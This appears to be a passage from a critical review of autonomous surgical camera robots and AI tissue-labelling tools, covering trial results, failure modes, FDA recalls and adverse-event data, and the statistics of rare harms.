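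The advantage disappeared in the bladder experiment, which took 33 minutes on average with the autonomous camera and 34 with manual control. With the autonomous camera, residents, who were still in training, were 1 minute 49 seconds faster on average, and fellows, the less senior specialists, were 1 minute 41 seconds faster. Attending surgeons, the most senior group, were 2 minutes 44 seconds slower. With only ten people across the three groups, one slow session could change any of these averages considerably.

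Amin and colleagues measured how many practice sessions the students needed to become competent. With the robotic holder, they needed 5.5 sessions instead of 7.6 to learn to move pegs, and 3.6 instead of 6.8 to learn to suture. The holder made no significant difference to guiding a needle or cutting out a circle, which required the camera to keep moving. They note that a person can reposition a camera much faster than the holder can. Their results support holding the camera still when the task allows it, which is nearly the opposite of what an instrument-following camera does.

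### Camera movements and the view

Automatic following kept the instruments in view for longer in both experiments by Da Col's group. In the bladder experiment, the time with at least one instrument out of view fell by about 9 minutes for residents, 4 for fellows and 5 for attending surgeons. This is the clearest result in favour of automation in any of the studies, but also the least surprising, because the software was built to keep the instruments in view. Having the instruments in view does not guarantee that the surgeons could see the tissue they needed to see.

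In the ring task, some of the improvement may have come from on-screen warnings that appeared when an instrument left the picture. Da Col and colleagues credit both the warnings and the camera, and their account suggests that only the two automated modes had the warnings. A fairer comparison would also show the warnings to people steering the camera by hand.

Autonomous control also increased the share of time volunteers could operate the instruments, but it does so by design, since only manual camera steering disables the instruments. Semi-autonomous control reduced the time volunteers spent repositioning the hand controls, because the robot moved the controls for them while the camera moved, though some volunteers found this unnatural.

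The comparative Maestro studies do not report how many times the camera moved or how many times surgeons overrode ScoPilot. Either figure would show more about the automation than operating time does, because a surgeon who switched on camera following and then corrected it every minute could still finish quickly.

Image quality has received even less attention. *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control* suggests that a robotic holder may improve it, but the trial did not measure it. The paper cites an earlier study in which the AESOP robot made fewer unintended movements and rotations than human assistants. This is evidence that a robot under the surgeon's control gives a steadier picture.

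### Workload and preference

In the AutoLap trial, the robot mainly benefited the assistants. On a seven-point posture scale where lower is better, assistants scored 2.6 with the robot and 3.7 when they held the camera. They also reported less physical discomfort and mental effort. Surgeons' posture and workload did not change significantly, and their average score for mental effort was slightly higher with the robot. The 30 cases were a mixed sample of five kinds of operation, although the researchers found no major differences between the kinds when they analysed them separately.

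Amin and colleagues found lower total workload with the FreeHand, 171 points compared with 196, mostly because of fewer distractions and less physical demand. They analysed questionnaires from only 22 of the 40 students, after removing one outlier from the FreeHand group. Students who drop out of a course may well have found it harder than those who stay, so the averages for either group could be misleading.

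People often prefer automatic cameras even when they perform no better with them. In the ring task, 11 of the 12 volunteers preferred autonomous control. In the study by Paul and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants preferred the automated camera, including the only surgeon mentioned in the published summary. Yet participants made more correct insertions on average with the human operator (7.71) than with the automated camera (6.96; p = 0.044). The summary states that the human-operated camera performed better, but prints these two numbers in the opposite order.

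The urologists were more divided. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 68 is the usual threshold for good usability, they gave the autonomous camera an average of 73. Residents gave it 91, fellows 73 and attending surgeons 57. They did not rate manual control, so their scores don't show whether they found the autonomous camera more usable.

Cadière and colleagues report that the operating surgeon was satisfied with Maestro in 92% of operations. That surgeon was usually the study's lead researcher, and the rating covered both arms, so it is weak evidence about the camera. One of the dissatisfied ratings followed an operation on the left side of the bowel in which the two arms obstructed each other.

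### Errors and the quality of the work

Few of these studies checked how well people did the task. Da Col and colleagues did not assess the finished bladders, so a reconstruction that would have leaked counted the same as a sound one. They recommend that experts inspect the results in future studies. Without such an inspection, the equal times in the two conditions do not show whether automation affected the quality of the sewing.

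Amin and colleagues measured competence with a single score that combined errors and speed. The two people who taught the course also assessed the students and knew which group each student was in. Amin and colleagues argue that the assessors could not have been kept from knowing the groups, because the robot's smooth picture would have revealed them, and that the assessors followed strict published rules on what counted as an error. The rules reduce the risk of bias, especially for errors that are easy to count, such as a dropped peg.

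Paul and colleagues counted correct insertions, a more direct measure of performance, and the count favoured the human operator by about 11%. However, it measures success at an exercise and does not capture errors specific to a moving camera, such as touching tissue with the lens or failing to show a structure that the surgeon needed to check. The gallbladder and bypass studies do not report those errors either.

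### Participants, comparators and practice

A robotic camera looks better when the human alternative is inexperienced. In Amin and colleagues' trial, the human camera assistants were other students from the same course, who had practised until they could show every part of the training box. Amin and colleagues argue that junior assistants often hold the laparoscope in real operations. This is a reasonable defence for a teaching hospital, but the trial still compares the robotic camera only with beginners. They accept that an experienced assistant would have improved the trial.

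In the bladder study, the attending surgeons had years of practice with manual camera control and only five minutes with the autonomous camera. Da Col and colleagues attribute the attending surgeons' poorer results to their habit of manual control. They may be right, but experts may also choose better views than the software and therefore lose more when it takes over. A single session cannot distinguish between these explanations. Giving attending surgeons several weeks with the system would help, because the difference should shrink if habit is the cause.

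Practice also affected results on the ring task, as it may have in Wagner and colleagues' tests of a learned controller. Volunteers improved significantly between the first and second rounds with semi-autonomous control, but not with the other two modes. They had only three minutes to get used to each mode, so the experiment probably underestimates how well semi-autonomous control can work. The underestimate matters because a semi-autonomous camera moves only on request, which makes it easier for the surgeon to predict.

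Both experiments by Da Col's group used a statistical test meant for separate groups of people, although the same people had tried each kind of control. Used this way, the test is more likely to miss a real difference than to find a false one. Their positive results are therefore more reliable than their negative ones, such as the finding that the bladder reconstruction took equally long with either kind of control.

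The gallbladder study has a different weakness, because anything else that changed at the clinic between the two periods could have affected the results. Azagury and colleagues point out that they used the same surgeons and consecutive patients, which is a strength. Their argument that randomisation was not feasible at such an early stage is less convincing, since the AutoLap trial had already randomised operations with a robotic holder, although its surgeons were well practised with the device.

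Developers ran some of the studies themselves. In the bladder experiment, one of the technical investigators acted as the surgeon's assistant. Cadière and colleagues could operate only when Moon Surgical's staff could travel to Brussels, and they acknowledge that the staff made setup easier than it would normally be.

Azagury and colleagues state that Moon Surgical had no role in the design, analysis or writing of the bypass study. The data came from a registry of patients treated after Maestro went on sale, probably Moon Surgical's *Maestro 1.1 Post-Market Registry*, an observational study with a planned enrolment of 600 patients. An independent analysis is valuable, but it cannot correct for how the registry collected its data or add information that nobody recorded, such as ScoPilot use.

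### Patient outcomes

Complications were uncommon in both comparative studies. After gallbladder removal, two of the 79 patients in each group had one. After gastric bypass, two of the 54 Maestro patients and four of the 54 others did. With so few cases, the bypass results are compatible with a Maestro complication rate anywhere from about a tenth of the conventional rate to more than two and a half times it.

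Azagury and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bypass with Maestro "proved safe and non-inferior to standard laparoscopy". To show non-inferiority, researchers normally decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then test whether the data rule out anything worse. Azagury and colleagues set no such margin. They also acknowledge that there were too few complications to draw conclusions about the complication rate, which is a sounder reading of the data than their claim of non-inferiority.

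Both studies report no device-related complications, but this finding depends on someone's judgement of what caused each complication. Cadière and colleagues had four complications in 50 patients and attributed none to Maestro. One happened before the team had brought the robot to the table, so the robot did not cause it. In another, a join in the bowel failed after a gastric bypass, and the patient needed intensive care. The researchers blamed surgical technique and ruled out poor exposure of the tissue. They may well be right, but the senior surgeon who made this judgement had also performed the operation. A review of the video by someone outside the team would be more convincing.

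### Why rare harm needs far larger numbers

Average time and workload are poor guides to rare injuries. Suppose a camera error causes an injury once in 500 operations and adds an hour each time. The average operation gets longer by 60 / 500 minutes, or about seven seconds, which is too little to notice when operating times normally vary by ten minutes or more. If the injury becomes apparent only days later, the operating time doesn't change. Workload could even fall while risk rises, if the surgeon relaxes because the camera seems to be maintaining the view.

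Counting injuries is more direct, but a small study may find none by luck. If the true rate of an injury is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

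*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 operations without an injury, it gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 / 300, or 1%, on the injury rate. If one patient in every hundred were injured on average, a surgeon would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 300 operations (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

| Operations with no event | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
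|---|---|
| 54 (bypass study) | 5.6% |
| 79 (gallbladder study) | 3.8% |
| 228 (all four Maestro series, if no patient appears twice) | 1.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 (planned size of the registry) | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to Maestro as a whole. For ScoPilot, *n* would be the number of operations in which ScoPilot was on. The comparative studies do not report that number, so their results cannot be used to calculate a limit on the rate of harm from automatic following. The calculation also assumes that the team notices every injury and attributes it correctly.

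Moon Surgical describes its dataset of more than 3,000 procedures as material for training and testing its software, not as a record of patient outcomes. If researchers had followed up all the patients and found no injuries from the camera, they could rule out an injury rate above 0.1%. Even then, results from earlier operations would not fully apply to ScoPilot as updated in June 2026.

Showing that an automated camera is no more dangerous than a human assistant would take even more operations, because injuries happen in conventional surgery too. A trial would need about 7,800 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from three injuries per 1,000 operations to six. No camera trial has come close to that size. Adverse-event reports are more likely to provide information about such rare failures, although they seldom show how many operations went well.

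## How camera errors happen and reach the patient

A camera error rarely injures a patient directly. Usually something else must also go wrong, such as the surgeon cutting tissue after misreading the picture. At most steps between the error and an injury, a software check, a physical limit on the arm or a person who notices the problem should stop the error from going further.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes a robotic heart or chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error the team could not clear. The surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic technique. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures.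 Switching techniques earlier might well have prevented the injury.

### The tracker follows the wrong object

Tracking software can mistake one object for another when tissue covers an instrument tip, or when a needle passes from one instrument to the other. The table shows how such a mistake could lead to bleeding or a cut duct.

| Step | Barrier | How the error can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The software takes another object for the target | A check that rejects uncertain detections and impossible jumps | The two objects are close together, so the estimate drifts without jumping |
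| The controller centres the wrong object | Limits on the camera's speed and range | The limits protect tissue from the lens but allow a slow move to a poor view |
| Important anatomy leaves the picture | The surgeon notices and overrides the camera | The picture stays sharp and steady while the surgeon concentrates on an instrument |
| The surgeon cuts without seeing the surroundings | A wider look before any cut that the surgeon cannot undo | The surgeon believes the present view is sufficient |

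Barriers add less protection when they rely on the same information. Suppose a software check, the surgeon and the assistant each miss one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all three. But the surgeon and the assistant watch the same picture, so a convincing error may well mislead both. If the assistant misses everything the surgeon misses, one in 100 gets through.

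In a teleoperated robot, software can compare the instrument position it finds in the image with the robot's joint readings, which are independent of the image. This is probably the most useful check on the tracker. A bedside camera holder can't make this comparison for hand-held instruments.

### An active instrument leaves the view

An automated camera can leave one instrument out of view when it follows another or moves in for a closer view. This is hazardous because the instrument is still inside the patient, and the surgeon can move it, close its jaws or send electric current through it without seeing it.

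The camera controller should keep both instrument tips in the frame, but many controllers follow only one. If the other instrument leaves the view, the surgeon should stop using it. A surgeon who forgets may press it into the bowel or burn an organ with it. Someone holding a hand instrument may feel the contact, but most console-operated robots provide little or no sense of touch. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists this limitation among the general risks of robotic surgery.

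The last barrier is an inspection before the team closes, because a small hole in the bowel may cause no symptoms until infection develops. Keenan and colleagues list two patients who died of sepsis after robotic hysterectomies because nobody detected a bowel injury in time, though they do not attribute either injury to an off-screen instrument. A camera that only follows instruments will not inspect the area unless the surgeon steers it there. The recording won't help afterwards either, since it contains only what the camera captured.

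### Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point

Medtronic sells software called Instrument Exit Point that warns of this hazard on its console-operated robot, Hugo. The FDA cleared the software in June 2026. According to the summary the FDA published, it analyses about ten endoscope images per second. A neural network finds each supported instrument, identifies its type and tracks it across images. When an instrument leaves the picture, the software marks where it was last visible.

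It supports three instruments: a bipolar Maryland forceps, a bipolar grasper and a pair of monopolar shears. All three use electric current, so they can burn tissue as well as press on it. A needle holder that leaves the camera's view triggers no warning.

The mark does not show where the instrument is now, which the software cannot determine because it works only from the image. The mark carries a label to make this clear and disappears after a limited time, so that surgeons do not come to rely on it. It appears on a separate monitor that supplements Hugo's own displays, which presumably keeps the processing from delaying the surgeon's main picture. However, a surgeon who doesn't look at the second monitor will miss the warning.

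The FDA summary does not explain why the software warns the surgeon instead of moving the camera. One likely reason is that surgeons often leave an instrument out of view deliberately and would not want the camera to move to show it. A mistaken camera movement could also change the view in the middle of a cut, whereas a mistaken warning would only make the surgeon glance at it. Regulation may also have influenced the choice. Medtronic obtained clearance by comparing the product with a display of tissue oxygen levels, and that comparison would have been much harder to make for software that controlled a robot.

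The surgeon still has to act on the warning. Automatically cutting the current to any off-screen instrument would be a stronger barrier, but Instrument Exit Point does not control equipment. A cut-off would also add risk, because smoke could hide the tip and trigger it just when the surgeon needed to seal a bleeding vessel.

Medtronic tested the software on surgical video, animal or human tissue outside the body, and simulated operations. The FDA summary states that the software met the company's criteria for timing, missed exits and false alarms, but gives no figures. Medtronic's *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026) describes the wider computer platform as "designed to continuously learn and evolve". The algorithm the FDA cleared is fixed, and the application included no plan for later changes.

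### The lens touches tissue

An automated camera can hit tissue if its software overestimates the distance to the target and moves the camera too close. It can also hit tissue when the estimate is correct, because the controller usually measures the distance to an instrument, and an organ may be closer to the lens. A minimum distance, a speed limit and a software boundary around delicate areas should all prevent contact unless the tissue moves.

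If the lens touches tissue, it usually picks up blood or fat and the picture blurs. The surgeon sees this immediately, stops and has the lens cleaned. The main danger is that a bleeding vessel continues to bleed while the camera is out. Poor images can also come from the electronics. Consumer Recalls USA's *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls The da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000)* reproduces a notice about badly calibrated camera controllers, which could produce dim or wrongly coloured pictures and more fogging.

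A laparoscope carries strong light to its tip, and the tip can burn tissue if it stays in contact. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2026) covers 1,357 systems equipped with a hand-held camera that emits both white light and near-infrared light, which people can't see. When staff turned off the white light to switch back to the robot's own endoscope, the near-infrared light could stay on. A laparoscope that looked dark could then burn the patient or a member of staff, or heat the sterile drapes.

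The FDA lists the device's design as the cause of the recall. In its instructions, Intuitive relies on staff to check the indicators on the light source before putting the camera down and to keep the monitor from blocking those indicators, which is a weak safeguard in a busy room. The recall concerns a camera that people hold and put down themselves, so it is evidence about heat rather than automated movement.

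### The picture rotates or lags

If the picture turns without the surgeon realising, the surgeon's hand goes in the wrong direction. Suppose the surgeon makes a quick movement of length *d* while the picture is rotated by an angle θ. The instrument ends up to one side of the intended path by:

*d* sin θ

For a 20 mm movement, a 10-degree rotation causes a sideways error of 3.5 mm, and a 30-degree rotation causes an error of 10 mm. At 180 degrees, the instrument moves in the opposite direction. Surgeons normally correct their movements as they watch, so these figures apply mainly to movements too quick to correct.

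A console-operated robot usually compensates when the camera rolls. It uses the camera's joint readings so that moving a hand control left moves the instrument left in the picture. The compensation fails if the robot's data on the orientation of the camera or the image is wrong. A surgeon using hand-held instruments has no such compensation and has to adapt to the rotated view.

A delayed picture shows the instrument behind its real position by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 20 mm per second with a quarter-second delay, that distance is 5 mm, so a surgeon who stops when the tip appears to reach a vessel has already gone 5 mm too far.

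Software can limit the camera's roll and compare each image's time stamp with a clock. The surgeon can also test the controls with a small movement in open space before approaching anything delicate. If these safeguards fail, the instrument may puncture or tear tissue while the surgeon watches a picture that seems normal.

### Obvious faults and plausible pictures

Each of these failures can be obvious or hard to notice, depending on its size and speed.

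| Failure | The surgeon usually sees it at once | The picture still looks plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The view jumps to another object | The view drifts slowly |
| Instrument out of view | The surgeon was watching that instrument | The instrument was idle or holding tissue at the edge |
| Lens contact | Blood or fat smears the lens | The side of the rod presses on tissue, or invisible light heats it |
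| Rotation or delay | The picture turns a long way or freezes during a movement | The picture turns by a few degrees or lags slightly |

A camera fault that leaves the picture looking plausible is in one respect more dangerous than an obvious fault, because most of the later barriers depend on someone noticing a problem. An obvious fault gives the team a chance to respond, though responding may still be difficult.

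FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) covers 47 da Vinci 5 consoles that Intuitive built with outdated software in the surgeon's viewer. If one of the viewer's two displays failed, the surgeon would still have a picture but lose depth perception. If both failed, the surgeon would see nothing, but the robot would leave the instruments active.

Intuitive told surgeons they could halt the instruments by lifting their head out of the viewer. The assistant should then move the instruments to a safe place while watching an external monitor. This is a good safeguard because the monitor does not depend on the failed displays. Anyone planning for such faults also has to decide when to abandon the robot. *When seconds matter*, a 2026 review of emergency robotic surgery, recommends fixed troubleshooting steps, timely conversion to another technique and team rehearsal.

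### Fault reports from 2000 to 2013

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, each report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report these incidents, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily.

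Alemzadeh and colleagues used language-processing software to analyse 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand. The reports included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Video or imaging problems, mainly lost or blurred pictures, appeared in 275 reports (2.6%). Eighteen of these involved injuries and none involved a death.

Imaging faults disrupted operations far more often than most other faults did. The team switched to a non-robotic technique in 145 of the 275 cases (53%), compared with about 7% of all malfunction reports. It postponed the operation in 94 cases, although a few cases may appear in both counts.

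These figures cover camera equipment from a period when surgeons steered the da Vinci camera themselves. The study has no category for a clear picture of the wrong place, the error automated cameras are most likely to add.

### Newer counts and recalls

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports about da Vinci robots from January 2015 to June 2025. Surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million operations with the robots in that period. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations. Their published summary gives no separate figure for cameras.

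FDA's *TPLC*, a running tally for each type of device, does count imaging problems. For surgical robots of the da Vinci type, it shows the following totals from 2021 to September 2026:

| Problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Image orientation incorrect | 607 |
| No display or image | 586 |
| Display or visual feedback problem | 175 |
| Poor quality image | 92 |
| Unintended system motion | 2,745 |
| Unintended movement | 2,566 |

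The four imaging categories together make up at most 1.3% of about 114,000 reports. Wrong orientation appears slightly more often than a missing picture, which is notable because a rotated picture can be much harder to recognise. The tally does not show how far the pictures were rotated, whether staff noticed before the operation, or what caused the problem.

### Why the reports give no rates

To calculate how often a fault occurs, researchers need to count every occurrence and every operation in which it could have occurred, and MAUDE provides neither count. Hsieh and Huang divide the number of reports by an estimate of all operations, but this gives a reporting rate, which can be far below the fault rate. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated that reported malfunctions amounted to 0.46% of operations, while studies from individual hospitals had found an average of 3%.

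Reporting also changes over time. The FDA's tally rose from 12,872 reports in 2024 to 49,305 in 2025. A change in what manufacturers report is a more likely explanation than a nearly fourfold increase in faults or in robot use. Alemzadeh and colleagues suspected a similar effect in 2012, when Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables.

Comparisons between robots have the same weakness. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single opening, had a reported injury rate about 30 times that of the X and Xi models. The difference is too large to ignore, but surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and hospitals may report problems with a newer device more readily.

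Researchers can calculate rates for the events in manufacturers' logs because the number of operations is known. UroToday (2025) describes a study that counted alerts, abandoned operations and conversions in Intuitive's records of 1,835,192 operations in 2022. But a robot creates an alert only for a fault it detects, and a camera that smoothly follows the wrong object may produce none. In *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025) found limited data on the frequency of even ordinary technical failures, although they concluded that injuries were uncommon.

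### Software decisions and mechanical faults

A team that sees an arm move without a command often cannot tell why it moved. In 2023, part of a Senhance arm continued to rotate after the surgeon disengaged the controls. The FDA attributed this to software design, and Asensus told hospitals to stop using the robot until it had updated the software. The FDA said no patient was harmed, according to Fierce Biotech's report on the recall. Senhance has automated camera control, but the FDA did not link it to the fault.

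That same year, Intuitive warned that a worn or defective screw mechanism could let the carriage on some da Vinci arms slide in or out uncontrollably. The FDA traced that problem to a change in a component. Staff might have described either fault as an arm moving by itself. The codes for unintended movement in the FDA's tally do not separate software from mechanical causes.

A wrong decision by camera software might not receive one of those codes, because the arm would have moved exactly as the software commanded. The report might mention only a bleeding vessel or a surgical mistake. To identify the cause, investigators would need the video and a log of when following was on, which target the software had selected and what the surgeon had commanded.

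### Has autonomous camera motion injured anyone?

None of these analyses or recalls traces an injury to autonomous camera motion. The legal cases selected by Keenan and colleagues include a settlement over a liver injury from "spontaneous arm movement" during gallbladder removal, but none names camera movement as the cause. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with Senhance and reports one severe bladder injury that the investigators judged probably related to the robot. That judgement concerns the robot as a whole and is not evidence against its camera control.

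The analyses also leave out the most relevant products. Alemzadeh and colleagues' data end in 2013, and Hsieh and Huang studied only da Vinci robots. The FDA's summary for Instrument Exit Point lists Maestro under a different product code from the one used in the tally of surgical robots. These counts could therefore all miss a report of an injury involving ScoPilot.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that automated cameras have not caused many obvious injuries. It says little about rare or unnoticed ones, even if a complete search of the reports were to find nothing. The rule of three assumes that someone detects and reports every injury. If only a fraction *r* of injuries lead to a report that identifies the camera as the cause, the upper limit on the injury rate after *n* operations without such a report becomes:

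*p* ≈ 3 / (*n r*)

Suppose surgeons had used automatic following in 3,000 operations and no one had reported an injury caused by it. With perfect reporting, the injury rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If hospitals reported one injury in six, that upper limit would rise to 0.6%. If only one in ten of those reports correctly identified the camera as the cause, it would rise to 6%, which is too high to be reassuring.

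## Identifying tissue during surgery, and what follows from a wrong label

Even with the camera in the right place, a surgeon can mistake one structure for another. Dyes, special cameras and software can mark tissue on the picture to prevent this, but a wrong mark can cause the same mistake. Much of the research concerns gallbladder removal, where the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which leads out of the gallbladder, and leave intact the larger bile duct it joins.

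*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports that major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15–0.36% of laparoscopic cholecystectomies. It cites an analysis of 252 injuries in which the main cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and poor technique in only a few. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the larger bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it as intended.

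### Fluorescent dye in near-infrared light

An established method uses a dye, usually indocyanine green (ICG):

1. A member of the team injects the dye into a vein. The liver gradually passes it from the blood into the bile, so it shows blood vessels first and bile ducts later.
2. A laser in the camera's light source illuminates the tissue with near-infrared light.
3. The dye absorbs this light and gives off light of a slightly longer wavelength. A filter blocks the reflected laser light, so the sensor records mainly the glow from the dye.
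4. The system displays the glow as a bright colour on the ordinary picture or beside it.

The dye collects in the duct by itself, so no software has to recognise the duct. Near-infrared light also passes through a few millimetres of tissue, so a duct may show through thin fat. However, the surgeon still has to decide whether a glowing tube is the cystic duct or the main one. A dark area can also contain a duct, since the signal depends on the dose, timing, tissue thickness and any inflammation, as Cosma and colleagues point out.

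The FDA cleared Intuitive's da Vinci Firefly Imaging System, which works this way, in May 2026. Innolitics' *da Vinci Firefly Imaging System* lists its permitted uses, which include assessing vessels, blood flow and the main bile ducts outside the liver, and seeing lymph vessels and nodes. Surgeons may also use it with pafolacianine, a dye that binds to some cancers. They may not rely on it alone to show bile ducts. Under the wording for an earlier version, which Innolitics also reproduces, surgeons are to combine it with white light and, when indicated, an X-ray of the ducts.

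### Spectral imaging

An ordinary colour camera records three broad bands of light: red, green and blue. A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands, which can reveal differences that look identical to the eye. HyperSnap, from the British company Hypervision Surgical, does this in a single exposure:

1. A mosaic of tiny filters covers the sensor, so each pixel records only one narrow band.
2. A neural network fills in the missing bands and sharpens the picture.
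3. Software estimates the tissue's optical properties from the reconstructed spectrum. Blood with plenty of oxygen absorbs light differently from blood with little, so the software can estimate oxygen saturation.
4. The system shows the result on the surgical display.

The FDA cleared HyperSnap in June 2025. According to Innolitics, the evidence came from three animal studies and 12 artificial blood samples, with no human clinical data. The tests included clamping the blood supply to the bowel and checking that the camera detected the change. These results support the claim that the camera measures oxygen, which can help a surgeon judge whether a piece of bowel will survive, but they do not show that it can tell a duct from an artery.

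Hypervision Surgical nevertheless calls the system "real-time surgical decision support". In July 2025, imec's *Hypervision Advances Surgical Intelligence with Next-Generation AI-Enabled Spectral Imaging* reported that clinical evaluations were under way in several UK hospitals. These evaluations should provide the missing evidence from patients.

### Neural networks on ordinary video

Segmentation software needs no dye or special camera. It learns from examples:

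1. Surgeons outline structures on still images from past operations.
2. Developers train a network to assign each pixel to a structure or to the background, adjusting it until its areas resemble the surgeons' outlines.
3. During an operation, the network gives each pixel a score for each structure.
4. The software colours the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process on later images.

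Software identifies tissue by the same method it uses to find instruments, but tissue is harder to identify. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a network for stomach surgery that recognises 18 kinds of instrument and anatomy. The network performed less well on organs than on instruments, which have firm edges and keep their shape. Lowering the threshold for labelling tissue makes the software miss less of it but label more of it wrongly.

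Japan approved a product of this type, Eureka α, in April 2024. Its maker, Anaut (2024), shows it colouring connective tissue blue. Surgeons often cut through this loose tissue because it separates organs, so the blue areas suggest where it may be safe to cut. According to NS Medical Devices, the software displays them on a second monitor, leaving the main picture clear.

### Scans laid over the live picture

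Software can also build a three-dimensional model from a scan taken before surgery and draw it over the live video. To do so, it has to find the rotation and shift that align the scan with the patient, a step called registration.

*FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, which overlays a model made from an MRI or CT scan on video from inside a joint. The FDA authorised it in July 2026 for one task, placing the tunnel in the thigh bone during a first reconstruction of the knee's anterior cruciate ligament. Patients must be at least 18, and the surgeon must be able to use rigid bone as a reference. Devices of this class continuously track markers that the surgeon temporarily fixes inside the joint.

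The restriction to bone matters because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. During keyhole surgery in the abdomen, gas inflates the abdomen and the surgeon moves the organs, so a scan of the liver soon stops matching the liver. Augmented reality systems for brain surgery have a similar difficulty because the brain can shift once the surgeon opens the skull, even though the skull itself is rigid. 24x7's *FDA clears augmented reality navigation platform* reports the clearance of one such system, from Medivis, which maps scans onto the operating field.

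A label can be wrong because the software has misaligned the anatomical model with the patient (a registration error) or misidentified the tissue (a recognition error). If the software misjudges the model's orientation by 2 degrees, a point 40 mm from the centre of rotation appears about 1.4 mm out of place. Other points shift with it in a regular pattern, so a surgeon can often detect the error by touching a known landmark with a tracked probe. Recognition errors have no such pattern, and a network may label the gallbladder perfectly but mislabel the duct beside it.

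An overlay can contain both kinds of error. If the software draws a bone's edge incorrectly when it builds the model, perfect registration will put that incorrect edge exactly where planned.

### What the products may claim

| Product | Method | Decision | Permitted or described use |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci Firefly | Fluorescent dye | FDA clearance, May 2026 | Showing vessels, blood flow, lymphatics and, with other methods, bile ducts |
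| HyperSnap | Spectral imaging | FDA clearance, June 2025 | Augmented surgical video; tests covered tissue oxygen |
| Eureka α | Neural network on video | Japanese approval, April 2024 | Highlighting connective tissue |
| TESSA | Scan laid over video | FDA De Novo, July 2026 | Guiding one bone tunnel in knee surgery |

None of the US decisions in the table covers software that labels a duct in ordinary laparoscopic video. The FDA has, however, cleared software that labels anatomy live on ultrasound. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears SmartAlpha's AI for guiding nerve blocks* describes Nerveblox, which highlights 50 structures to help clinicians guide a needle.

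A headset that shows surgical video may look similar to these products without identifying tissue. In July 2026, the FDA authorised one such headset, Stryker's SportSuite Vision, to display video and scans during hip surgery. Its instructions must tell the team to keep an ordinary monitor available as a backup.

### Overlap, sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually score segmentation by how well the software's area overlaps the experts' area. Two scores are common:

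*intersection over union* = shared area / area covered by either

*Dice score* = 2 × shared area / sum of the two areas

The Dice score and intersection over union both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The Dice score is the same as the F1 score calculated over pixels. It is higher than intersection over union for any partial overlap, so an intersection over union of 0.70 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.82. Readers comparing two systems should check that both were measured with the same score.

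Overlap scores also penalise the same error more in small structures. If the software outlines a long strip of width *w* but places it *s* too far to one side, the intersection over union is (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*). A shift of 1 mm gives 0.60 for a duct 4 mm wide and 0.95 for an organ 40 mm wide. A high average across all structures may therefore hide poor results on the duct that the surgeon most needs to see.

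*Sensitivity* is the share of places containing the structure that are marked by the software. *Specificity* is the share of places without the structure that are left unmarked. *Precision* is the share of marks that are correct.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can hide a serious weakness. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector for the main bile duct in dye-assisted operations. On short video clips, it had an accuracy of 94.4% and a sensitivity of 99.4%. But 468 of the 499 clips contained the duct, and the detector wrongly reported it in 25 of the other 31, a specificity of 19.4%. A program that answered "duct" every time would have had an accuracy of 93.8%.

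### Safe and dangerous zones in gallbladder removal

Madani and colleagues developed GoNoGoNet, which marks where it is safe to dissect instead of naming each structure. *Computer vision in surgery*, a 2022 review, describes it, and its later tests make it a useful case to study.

*Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* explains how the developers built the system. They took ten images from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut the cystic structures. Three expert surgeons outlined the liver, the gallbladder, the triangle of tissue between them and the bile duct, and the "Go" and "No-Go" zones. A fourth reviewed the outlines. The "Go" zone lay within the triangle, near the lower edge of the gallbladder. The "No-Go" zone included the deepest part of the triangle and the tissue around the main bile duct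 and the vessels entering the liver.

In tests on the developers' own data, the F1 score was 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone. In a later prospective test on outside data, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.80. Overall accuracy was 92%, but the software found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. The high accuracy came largely from the background, which fills most of the image and is easy to classify.

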